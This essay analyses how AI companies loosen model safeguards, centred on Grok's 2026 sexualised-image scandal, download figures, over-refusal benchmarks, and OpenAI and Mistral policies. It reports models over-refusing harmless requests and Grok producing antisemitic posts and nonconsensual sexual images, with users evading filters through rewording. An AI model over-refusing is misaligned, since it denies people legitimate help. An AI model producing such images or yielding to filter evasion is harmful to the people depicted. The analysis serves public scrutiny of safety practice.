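The oldest of Musk's three defenses of Grok's permissiveness is that fewer guardrails make it "maximally truth-seeking". He argues that rival companies train their models to be "woke" and therefore to lie. xAI repeated the argument when it sued to block Colorado's AI law in April 2026, saying it had built Grok to answer to "only evidence and reason", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026).

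xAI has not always lived up to this. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without permission, and xAI removed it. Users could find the instruction because xAI left its system prompts open to inspection, which counts in the company's favour.

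The second reason is opposition to censorship. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and soon afterwards the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. It is unclear how much the instruction contributed, but xAI withdrew it and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

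The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk’s rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale*, a reprint of a Financial Times article, quotes a former employee who blamed haste. The person said staff were trying to force Grok towards a particular view "without sufficient safety testing" and were probably under pressure from Musk. If so, a political aim and a lack of time both played a part, and neither is the same as wanting more users.

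Musk's third argument is that the law should set the limit. In January 2026 he said that Grok obeys the laws of each country or state and refuses to produce anything illegal. He said that when "adversarial hacking" gets around this, xAI fixes the fault immediately. He also said that with adult settings on, Grok would show American users "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as an R-rated film might.

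These arguments are strongest for political speech and fiction. Someone who believes chatbots avoid awkward facts can sincerely want fewer refusals, and an invented adult in a sexual picture has no privacy to lose. But a ban on editing strangers' photographs to put them in bikinis wouldn't suppress any fact or opinion. Legality is also a weak defence, because a picture can humiliate someone without breaking the law where its maker lives.

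At least part of the failure also has an innocent explanation. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Landers, Cuevas and Craig in an interview for PBS that image safeguards are difficult to build because users keep looking for ways around them. American law also makes no exception for testers who check whether a model will produce child abuse images, so companies can't run the most important test without legal risk. That legal risk doesn't explain the failure to block bikini pictures of adults, since xAI's staff could legally have tested the feature on photos of themselves.

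### The new restrictions

Early in January a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent repairs, as quoted by Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers knew. The company's actions are easier to follow:

- On January 8 X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but critics accused the company of charging for abuse.
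- On January 14 X announced that nobody could use that account to put real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images, on X and in the separate Grok app, in places where they are illegal.

The public account then largely ignored requests for bikini images, though Conger and colleagues found that it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the United States, the Post's reporters could still use the Grok app to make revealing pictures of real people.

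Nine reporters tested Grok's new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (February 3, 2026). Grok sometimes made sexualised images even after the reporters warned that the people shown did not consent. The Independent reported that it did so even when told that those people were victims of abuse. But the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* noted that Grok's public account was producing far fewer such images than before. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) similarly found that the limits stopped obvious requests but could be bypassed with inventive wording.

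So the restrictions worked reasonably well in public and badly in private during their first weeks. Those tests can't show how well the restrictions worked by the end of the year, because the company says it has kept changing them. It said this in November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia had sued it over the images. By then xAI had become part of SpaceX and changed its name.

In the same statement, the company called the protection of children "non-negotiable" and blamed people who had broken its terms of use by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", as quoted in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company had sued one such user in July.

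In the first days of the flood, users didn't need to work hard to defeat the safeguards, though some surely did. Bouchaud found that plain words such as "put", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most common in requests for images, and documented cases of Grok carrying out openly sexual instructions about teenagers.

The company also wants the police to prosecute offenders, but it has given them little usable information. The US clearing house for reports of child abuse images has said that more than 90% of xAI's reports are unusable because they lack key information (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

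### Did xAI want users or a scandal?

The sexual images qualify as a case of weakened safeguards. According to staff, xAI reversed its own advice on sexual material in 2025. X also said in January that it would "continue to have zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, so Grok's posts fell below a standard the company claimed to have held all along. Grok's blunt political answers are a less clear case, because xAI had promised them from the beginning.

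The evidence that xAI removed restrictions to make Grok popular varies by product. It is strong for the companions, because their written instructions were designed to hold users' attention. It is moderate for the new approach to sexual material, which coincided with Musk's push for longer conversations, though only unnamed people have linked the two. For the editing feature on X, nobody has published a message or plan showing that managers left out a filter to avoid losing users.

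Oregon and Virginia allege that xAI gave Grok weaker safeguards to lure users, though so far these are only accusations. Virginia's complaint describes "a market opportunity for more profits". Oregon's attorney general called the missing safeguards "a feature, not a bug". According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, a group of 35 attorneys general had used almost the same words in January.

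The companions would almost certainly have had stronger safeguards if xAI hadn't cared about popularity, since a character built to hold attention has little other purpose. xAI could also have released the editing feature with better safeguards, since it blocked the most obvious requests within 16 days of the launch. But with so few safety staff and three senior departures that month, it might have released the feature without a proper filter even if it hadn't been pursuing growth.

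xAI could also have wanted more users without wanting a scandal. Musk clearly enjoyed some of the attention, and during the uproar he boasted about Grok's app store ranking and about heavy use slowing it down. But scandal was expensive for X, which was trying to win back advertisers. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, several marketers had told the Financial Times that such incidents would make this harder.

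The January restrictions are more consistent with wanting users than with wanting outrage. X first restricted the public account, where everyone could see the pictures, whereas a company that wanted outrage would have left that account unrestricted. X left the app more permissive, so Americans could go on making the images where few others would notice. Musk's principle of allowing whatever is legal could explain the looser rules in the app, but not the stricter ones on X, which applied even where the pictures were lawful.

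## Does controversy over a model with few restrictions win lasting customers?

The scandal over Grok's images may have helped xAI even if nobody there wanted it. Some critics of AI companies assume that controversy works as free advertising. Spelled out, their argument has five steps:

1. A model with few restrictions produces shocking output.
2. Journalists and social media users spread the news.
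3. The news leads people to try the model.
4. Some of them stay and pay.
5. The company gains more from these customers than the scandal costs it.

xAI went through the first two steps with Grok's images in January 2026. Shocking output doesn't always become big news. Users had been asking Grok to undress women since spring 2025, but regulators opened their investigations only after Grok began posting the results in public replies on X. The other three steps depend on how customers behave. Research on publicity and figures on Grok's use offer some evidence about each.

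### How bad reviews affected book sales

The closest research on whether bad publicity can sell a product is about novels. *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity* (Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen, 2010) studied 244 hardcover novels that the New York Times reviewed between 2001 and 2003. It followed each book's weekly sales from four weeks before its review to four weeks after, and measured the jump that followed the review. Comparing these books with unreviewed novels would have been misleading, because the newspaper may choose books that are likely to sell anyway.

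To decide which reviews were negative, the researchers used a program to pick out sentences likely to contain opinions, then scored each sentence separately. They counted a review as negative if fewer than half of its opinions were favourable.

| Author's earlier books | Sales after a good review | Sales after a bad review |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | +41% | +45% |
| Two to nine | +32% | +15% |
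| Ten or more | +52% | −15% |

Bad reviews raised sales for new authors about as much as good reviews did, but reduced sales for established authors. One new novel, *Fierce People*, sold more than four times as many copies after a thoroughly hostile review.

The figures for bad reviews are imprecise. Only 23 books by established authors received one, and neither the 45% rise nor the 15% fall is statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference between the two is significant, so the study is better evidence that fame changes the effect of a bad review than of the size of either effect.

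Berger and colleagues think that a bad review makes more people aware of a book but lowers their opinion of it. The gain in awareness is large for a new author, because hardly anyone has heard of them. Everyone who might buy a John Grisham thriller already knows about it, so a bad review only lowers their opinion of it.

They tested this by giving 252 people a good or bad review and telling them it was about either Grisham's next book or a novel the researchers had invented. Participants who answered straight away were less willing to buy either book if its review was bad. Among those who answered after a long series of unrelated tasks, a bad review still made people less willing to buy Grisham's book. It no longer made a difference to the unknown novel, apparently because people remembered the title but forgot that the review was bad.

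Another experiment, with 137 people, compared a bad review with no review. The bad review made people less willing to buy the Grisham book and more willing to buy the unknown one, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). It made participants more aware of the unknown novel but didn't improve their opinion of it.

### What this means for chatbots

By the same reasoning, controversy could help a new chatbot a good deal but ChatGPT very little. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users by June 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), so almost every possible customer has heard of it. A small company therefore has a reason to tolerate publicity that OpenAI or Google would try to avoid. Grok was in between. It had tens of millions of users before the scandal, but many people who knew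 the name had probably never considered using it.

A reader who dislikes a novel has already paid for it, but a chatbot is usually free to try and earns little unless people return. Bad publicity could therefore bring a chatbot many downloads but hardly any income.

The criticism also differs in content. A hostile reviewer warns readers that a book is dull or badly written, whereas journalists reported that Grok would make pictures other chatbots refused to make, which anyone who wanted such pictures could take as a recommendation. Forgetting matters less here, because readers can download an app a minute after reading about it. If the scandal did attract users within days, curiosity or a wish to use the feature explains this better than a half-remembered name.

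### The jump in downloads

Grok gained users during the scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues reported Sensor Tower's estimate that Grok's average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher on January 1–19, 2026 than on the same days in December. Molla reported in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that Grok rose from 44th to 4th place in Apple's App Store and from 62nd to 13th on Google Play between the day after Christmas and the second week of January.

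Other counts agree on the direction but not on the amount:

| Who counted | What they counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | Monthly downloads | About 11 million (December) | About 16 million (January) |
| Similarweb | Monthly users of the app | About 47 million (December) | Just over 60 million (January) |
| AppMagic | Monthly downloads | Over 20 million (January) | 8.3 million (April) |
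| SpaceX | Monthly users of Grok's features, including on X | About 89 million (end of 2025) | About 117 million (end of March) |

The technology site Aigazine published the Similarweb figures, and the Wall Street Journal reported AppMagic's. SpaceX's figures come from the filing it made before selling shares to the public, as summarised in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026).

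AppMagic's January figure is at least a quarter higher than Similarweb's, because outside firms have to estimate what only the company can count. Platformer's *Are the Twitter clones in trouble?* notes that such estimates often differ from companies' own numbers but are useful for seeing whether a service is growing or shrinking. The safest comparisons are between figures from the same firm. For example, AppMagic's April figure is lower than Similarweb's November estimate of 10 million downloads, but that doesn't mean downloads had fallen below their level before the scandal.

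### Other reasons for the growth

Grok was already growing before January. Similarweb's estimate of its monthly users rose from about 41 million in November 2025 to 47 million in December, the third increase in a row, according to Aigazine. At that rate, Grok would have had about 53.5 million users in January. It had about 7 million more, so the earlier trend could account for roughly half of the month's increase. For downloads, the trend could account for only about a quarter. This calculation is crude because growth might not have continued at the same rate.

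A much-quoted figure on market share is even less useful for judging the scandal's effect. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported an estimate by the data firm Apptopia that Grok's share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later. But Grok's separate app had only just reached the United States in January 2025. *Elon's ChatGPT Competitor Finally Got Its Own App* (Ariel, 2025) reported that it worked only on iPhones and was available in six countries. Most of the rise probably happened before the bikini pictures became known.

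xAI can also promote Grok on X without paying for advertisements. When the app arrived in the United States, Musk and others praised it there, and X sent notifications to users' phones. Ariel estimates that Americans downloaded it 184,000 times in the first week, against 96,000 for Claude in its own first week. In its filing, SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products.

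However, promotion on X doesn't seem to explain most of the later growth. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's American users who also used X fell from 63% to 46% over three quarters. Fewer than 1% of visits to the X app led straight to the Grok app, although that share had doubled since December. Many newcomers therefore came from outside X. News coverage could have attracted them, but the pattern would be the same if the app were becoming popular for ordinary reasons.

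The new picture-editing feature's effect on downloads is the hardest to separate from the scandal's, because the two began at almost the same time. Some people may have downloaded Grok because they saw a friend's harmless edited photo. X also limited free pictures from Grok's public account, but the limit mostly didn't apply to the separate app. People who wanted free pictures may therefore have installed the app, whatever they thought of the controversy.

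Comparing countries could help show whether coverage of the scandal increased Grok's downloads. Berger and colleagues had sales figures by city for 33 of the books they studied, and found that reviews in the New York Times raised sales much more in New York, where more people read the newspaper. If Grok's downloads rose most in countries where the scandal received the most coverage, and the same features were available everywhere, that would be fairly good evidence that the coverage was responsible.

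### How many stayed and paid

By April, AppMagic's count of new downloads had fallen by more than half from January. A drop was to be expected as the news faded and xAI restricted the pictures, particularly for people who didn't pay. It doesn't show that the people who downloaded the app in January had stopped using it.

Some of them probably stayed. At the end of March, more than two months after X tightened its rules, SpaceX counted about 31% more users than at the end of December. Its count includes anyone who used a Grok feature inside X during the month, so some may have done little more than ask the chatbot to explain a post.

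Apptopia's figures on the app are better evidence about loyalty. It estimated that 36% of American users stopped using Grok in the first quarter of 2026. That rate is high, but it had fallen steadily from 45% in the spring of 2025. Over the same period, the most active tenth of users doubled their time in the app, from about 58 minutes a day to nearly two hours. If most of the January newcomers had tried Grok once and left, the overall rate would probably have risen. However, settling the matter would require a separate rate for people who joined that month, which Apptopia doesn't give.

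Few of Grok's users pay. SpaceX reported 1.9 million subscribers to SuperGrok plans and 4.4 million to X's Premium plans, according to Social Media Today. Fortune (2026) divided the SuperGrok subscribers by Grok's 117 million users and got 1.6%, compared with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. Grok's figure is a little low because some people subscribe to X Premium partly to use the chatbot. Including every X Premium subscriber would raise it to 5.4%, which is certainly too high, since many of them pay for other things. Fortune also reports that only 3% of businesses have adopted xAI, according to Ramp, a business-payments company.

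An app can earn a good income without a large audience. 非凡产研's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), a Chinese analysis of AI apps, warns that download rankings mislead because one new feature or advertising campaign can raise an app's position. Claude is not known for having few restrictions, but the analysis estimates that its app takes in 21.8% as much money as ChatGPT's with 8% as many users.

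By the end of 2026, Grok's growth had largely stalled, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), which notes that companies measure use differently. SpaceX's newest success is Grok Bot, a separate product launched in August that carries out tasks such as processing invoices and drafting emails. It has no free version. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that it had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September, and that businesses were its fastest-growing customer group.

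The January scandal probably doesn't explain Grok Bot's growth in the autumn. Similarweb estimated that it still had fewer than 100,000 daily users in early September, eight months after the scandal, and more than 600,000 by October 26, according to IT之家's *连续16天增长创纪录* (2026). From October 12, new users could get it through an X subscription, which may have helped. These customers aren't clearly profitable, since Musk wrote that the cost of serving them had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue".

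### Did the gain exceed the cost?

Nobody outside SpaceX can answer this precisely, but a rough estimate of the revenue is possible. If the scandal brought in all of the 7 million users above the earlier trend, and 1.6% of them paid SuperGrok's standard price of $30 a month for a year, the company would have earned about $40 million. At 5.4%, it would have earned about $136 million. Both figures are generous because they leave out the cost of running the chatbot and any cancellations or cheaper plans.

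SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in lawsuits as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to Wired's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. If more than about a quarter of that money was for the images, the expected legal losses alone would exceed even the higher estimate of revenue from the extra subscriptions.

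The surge may also have raised xAI's valuation. SpaceX's purchase a month later valued the company at $250 billion, and 0.1% of that is $250 million. If a busier app persuaded investors that xAI was worth slightly more, its owners could have gained more on paper than from all the new subscriptions. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley academic who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Washington Post that AI companies are trying to show that their user bases are growing. But the investigations may also have led investors to value xAI less, and it's unclear from the price of the deal which effect was larger.

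The scandal could also have deterred potential xAI customers, especially women. In February 2026, 82% of Grok's weekly users in the United States were men, compared with half of ChatGPT's, according to Apptopia. The imbalance was much older than the scandal and had been shrinking, but an app that became famous for undressing women was unlikely to attract many more of them. Apptopia warned that the imbalance could also put off advertisers.

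SpaceX's AI division earned $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about nine times as much as a year earlier, but the increase had little to do with Grok's fame. Osmonbekov reports that much of the growth came from renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. In Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), the market strategist Cory Johnson said SpaceX had capacity to rent out because Grok had not impressed customers.

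### Launches that spread without a scandal

AI companies have often won users quickly by giving them something new to do. After Grok 3 launched in February 2025, people downloaded Grok from Apple's App Store more than a million times in six days, and it narrowly beat ChatGPT on one of those days, according to Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week*. Appfigures also estimates that Grok's daily iPhone downloads rose from 52,000 to 197,000 around the launch of Grok 4 that July. The flirtatious companions released a few days later produced a smaller jump, though only paying subscribers could use them. The rise around Grok 4's launch can't be credited to the model's abilities alone, because the chatbot's praise of Hitler had been in the news the same week.

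Two image generators from larger companies attracted more users than any scandal did. In March 2025 ChatGPT users filled social networks with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and Altman said the service had gained a million users in one hour. OpenAI relaxed some of its rules on images at that launch, but the pictures people shared most were harmless. Google released its Nano Banana Pro image generator alongside Gemini 3 in late 2025. Nolan reports that Gemini grew from 650 million monthly users to more than 750 million in one quarter, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave Gemini 3 part of the credit. Grok gained about 28 million users in the quarter of its scandal, but it grew at a faster rate because it started with far fewer.

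Advertising can also attract customers. In February 2026, Anthropic, whose warnings about its own models some critics regard as publicity, ran a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked ChatGPT. Appfigures concluded that the advertisement worked even better than Anthropic expected, according to a summary on Ariel's page. An advertisement is expensive upfront, but the company chooses the message and doesn't have to set money aside for lawsuits from people who appear in it.

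These launches weaken the free-publicity argument, because a company that wants attention can get it in other ways. The attention Grok received is therefore not a good reason to think that xAI needed a scandal. The launches also make the later fall in Grok's downloads less surprising, since interest in a new feature usually fades whether or not it offended anyone.

### What would show that a scandal was planned?

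Calling the scandal a marketing plan means claiming that managers expected the outrage and accepted it because they thought it would bring in customers. Download figures can't establish this, since an accidental scandal would have attracted the same curious people. The best proof would be a message from before the launch in which a manager predicted that offensive pictures would make Grok popular. Evidence that managers left out a working filter to get publicity would be almost as good.

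The public evidence is much weaker. Musk boasted about Grok's popularity after downloads had risen, which shows that he was happy to use the attention but doesn't show that he arranged it. He wrote at the time that the company was still adding computers to cope. This may suggest that it hadn't planned for a surge, although AI companies often run short of computing power even at launches they have prepared for months.

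Musk reportedly favoured time spent talking to Grok as a measure. That fits a different aim from attracting curious visitors, because someone who opens the app and leaves after one picture adds almost no time.

SpaceX told investors that it had deliberately loosened some of Grok's modes. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company's filing, which describes features "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs". In the same filing, SpaceX warned that these modes could attract regulators and damage its reputation. But companies have to disclose such risks before they sell shares, and SpaceX did so months after the uproar, so the warning is weak evidence of what managers expected in December. Oregon's and Virginia's lawsuits may produce better evidence if the states obtain the messages that xAI's managers exchanged before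 they released the editing feature.

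## When is a looser rule a reasoned choice and not a concession to the market?

SpaceX told investors that it had loosened some of Grok's modes on purpose. A company can have good or bad reasons for doing this, and the most common good reason is to reduce over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. Someone who asks a chatbot "How to kill a python process" wants to stop a program written in Python, but the words resemble a question about killing a snake. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which gives this example, explains that over-refusal can increase when developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests more often.

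### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers need to test the model on two sets of requests, one harmful and the other harmless but similar in wording, and calculate an error rate for each. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers unsafely. Neither rate means much without the other, because a model that refused everything would have a harmful compliance rate of 0% and be useless.

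Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 open-weight models. Four of them show how much models differ:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.032). A model that refuses a lot is not necessarily safe. Airavata, an Indian model, refused four in ten harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. With so few models, the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative. Comparing different models also can't show what happens when a developer adjusts one of them.

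Two other AI models graded the answers. Their grades gave similar over-refusal rates but often differed on which answers were harmful, so the last column is less certain.

A low refusal rate on harmless written requests may not carry over to speech. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that process audio. Qwen3-Omni, a relative of the Qwen model in the table, refused 48.8% of the test's harmless requests. Over-refusal also varied with the system prompt.

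### Moving the threshold or improving the filter

Suppose a misuse filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a threshold. A company tests an old filter and a better one on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, with these invented results:

| Danger score | Old filter: harmless | Old filter: harmful | Better filter: harmless | Better filter: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
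| Below 40 | 700 | 20 | 900 | 10 |
| 40 to 60 | 200 | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Above 60 | 100 | 900 | 30 | 960 |

With a threshold of 40, the old filter blocks 30% of the harmless requests and misses 2% of the harmful ones. If the company raises the threshold to 60, the filter blocks only 10% of the harmless requests but misses 10% of the harmful ones. If the company instead keeps the threshold at 40 and installs the better filter, it blocks 10% of the harmless requests and misses 1% of the harmful ones.

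The company could also install the better filter and raise the threshold to 60. Wrongful refusals would then fall to 3%, but 4% of harmful requests would get through, twice as many as at the start. The company could truthfully announce that it had improved its filter and cut wrongful refusals by 90%, even though its safeguard was weaker.

Whether a looser threshold is worth it depends on how common and how serious the harmful requests are. Suppose the old filter examines 100,000 suspicious-looking requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Raising its threshold from 40 to 60 would let through 19,800 more harmless requests and 80 more harmful ones. That is a good tradeoff if the 80 requests are for tasteless jokes, but a terrible one if they are for help with a weapon.

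### The arguments for fewer restrictions

Many people think adults should be free to make choices that others find distasteful. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that ChatGPT should flirt with adults who ask it to and help them write stories that depict suicide. But a chatbot can't see who is typing, and the businessman Mark Cuban, quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), doubted that OpenAI could keep children out. He also said nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be. If chatbots are very addictive, an adult's wish to keep talking is poor evidence that the conversation is good for them.

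Free inquiry is a broader argument for looser rules. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model doesn't cause significant harm. Over-refusal can get in the way of discussion. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to help a user create a website about free speech because the site would feature "debatable content".

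Supporters of looser rules add that much dangerous information is already on the internet. But 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* argues that search engines have restrictions too. When its reporters asked Google how to kill a wife, the first result was a domestic violence hotline, while a chatbot from the French company Mistral suggested methods. Unlike a web page, a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions and tailor its advice to the user's situation.

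Security engineers have to attack their own systems to find the weaknesses, so a model that won't help with attacks is of little use to them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026). But criminals can use the same help. A company can serve the engineers without loosening the rule for everyone, as Anthropic does by offering Mythos to vetted users, although vetting takes time and probably favours well-known organisations.

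Refusals can also be politically one-sided. The Model Spec says that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", as quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% about Latinos. An older Llama model refused a user who had only written about being proud to be Jewish. Neutrality requires a company to treat every group alike, but it can do that with strict rules as well as loose ones. The models in the study also protected disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, and fewer refusals wouldn't correct that.

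### OpenAI's image rules of March 2025

OpenAI's earlier DALL·E image generators were supposed to block every picture of a public figure. On March 25, 2025, the company added image generation to GPT-4o and dropped this ban for adults, who could opt out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave fuller reasons that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, in the newsletter reservoirsamples. Jang argued that OpenAI's staff should not decide who was important enough to protect, and that people who fear the worst case tend to overlook the good a ban prevents. The model had also refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier or their eyes look more Asian, which wrongly implied that these features were offensive. Jang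 expected some to accuse OpenAI of lowering its standards, but thought this would be unfair to the team's research and debates.

OpenAI replaced the ban with several narrower checks. The chat model could refuse a request, filters could block it before the system drew anything, and another model checked the finished picture. Rules for children stayed strict, and users couldn't edit realistic photographs of them. In tests, the filter for such photographs recognised 97% of them, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as showing a real child did not show one. OpenAI deliberately set the filter to err towards flagging too many pictures.

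The company also measured both kinds of error across the whole system:

| Test | Safeguards | Rule-breaking output | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations based on testers' attacks | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| | Filters and chat model's refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Requests resembling ordinary use | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| | Filters and chat model's refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

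OpenAI launched with the chat model's refusals turned on, even though turning them on more than doubled wrongful refusals in the first test. A company that only wanted to please users would probably have left them off.

However, OpenAI was testing how well the system enforced the new rules, which allowed ordinary pictures of politicians. The results therefore can't show how much deception or distress the old ban had prevented. The opt-out is also a weak replacement for the ban, because it protects only people who know about it. UTS (2025), an Australian university, said two weeks after the launch that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could.

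Competition may have influenced the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that xAI's looser rules put pressure on OpenAI, and Grok had been generating images of politicians since August 2024. But nobody has published a message in which OpenAI's managers gave competition as a reason.

OpenAI still used layered checks of this kind in autumn 2026. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% to 1.41% of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 1.64% for the previous version. The differences were not statistically significant. The card also gives no rate of wrongful refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether any improvement came from better judgement or from blocking more.

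### The plan for erotica in ChatGPT

The February 2025 Model Spec already permitted written erotica in some contexts, according to Fortune (2025). That August, Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, and that the company could do many things to "juice growth" that would conflict with its long-term goals.

On September 16 Altman announced that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and that anyone whose age was unclear would be treated as under 18. A month later he said that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. When critics objected, he said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to age limits for films.

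OpenAI had therefore published its argument before announcing the feature, but it hadn't finished preparing. Altman didn't warn his staff about the announcement, which came hours after OpenAI introduced a council of advisers on wellbeing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds that Altman had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue.

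An expert on dating chatbots quoted in O'Brien's *Dating chatbot expert* (2025) also thought OpenAI wanted "quick money" because its subscriptions were not earning much. The timing fits a commercial motive, since the head of ChatGPT declared his "Code Orange" over competition that same month. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) accused OpenAI of "vacillating" on safety, because it had promised in September to put teenagers' safety ahead of freedom and privacy.

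In January 2026 the advisers unanimously opposed the plan. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get past the age check. OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

The age check, the main new safeguard, wasn't good enough. At one point it mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have let in about 12 million of them. OpenAI said that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that none could be foolproof. OpenAI could have admitted fewer minors by requiring stronger evidence of adulthood, but it would then have wrongly turned away more adults or had to ask them for identification.

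Engineers also struggled to make the models write explicit material without producing illegal scenarios, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI first postponed the launch to early 2026. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*, it postponed it again in March, saying other work had priority. Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely and said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats first. On September 6, 2026, the feature still had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained in force, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

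Commercial pressure also helped to keep a rule strict in this case. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and that the scandal over Grok's images had alarmed them. Their objections may have mattered more than those of the advisers, whom OpenAI had been prepared to overrule.

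OpenAI went ahead with protections for minors even without the adult feature. On August 18, 2026, it began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). This suggests that the age check was more than an excuse for selling erotica, although the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths gave OpenAI another reason to build it. In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that the teen version failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

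### Mistral and Abliteration

Some companies present a lack of refusals as an advantage. Mistral released its first model in September 2023 as a free file that users could share directly with each other, which made it practically impossible to withdraw. The company said open development was the best way to fight censorship and bias, and that outsiders could examine open models for flaws. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, praised the release.

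The safety researcher Paul Röttger collected answers from Mistral's model to 178 questions and found that it would readily discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and give instructions for violence. It refused some similar requests, with no obvious pattern. Röttger told 404 Media that his main objection was that Mistral had published no safety tests and hadn't mentioned safety at all. The company added a notice that the model had no "moderation mechanism" only after he posted the answers. Mistral may have published the model because it believes in openness, but that belief doesn't explain why it initially left out the warning.

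Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, sells access to models it advertises as AI that "doesn't say no". On August 31, 2026, it launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that lacks many of the original safeguards. Abliteration says the model will do security testing that others refuse. The model still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it can't make images or video.

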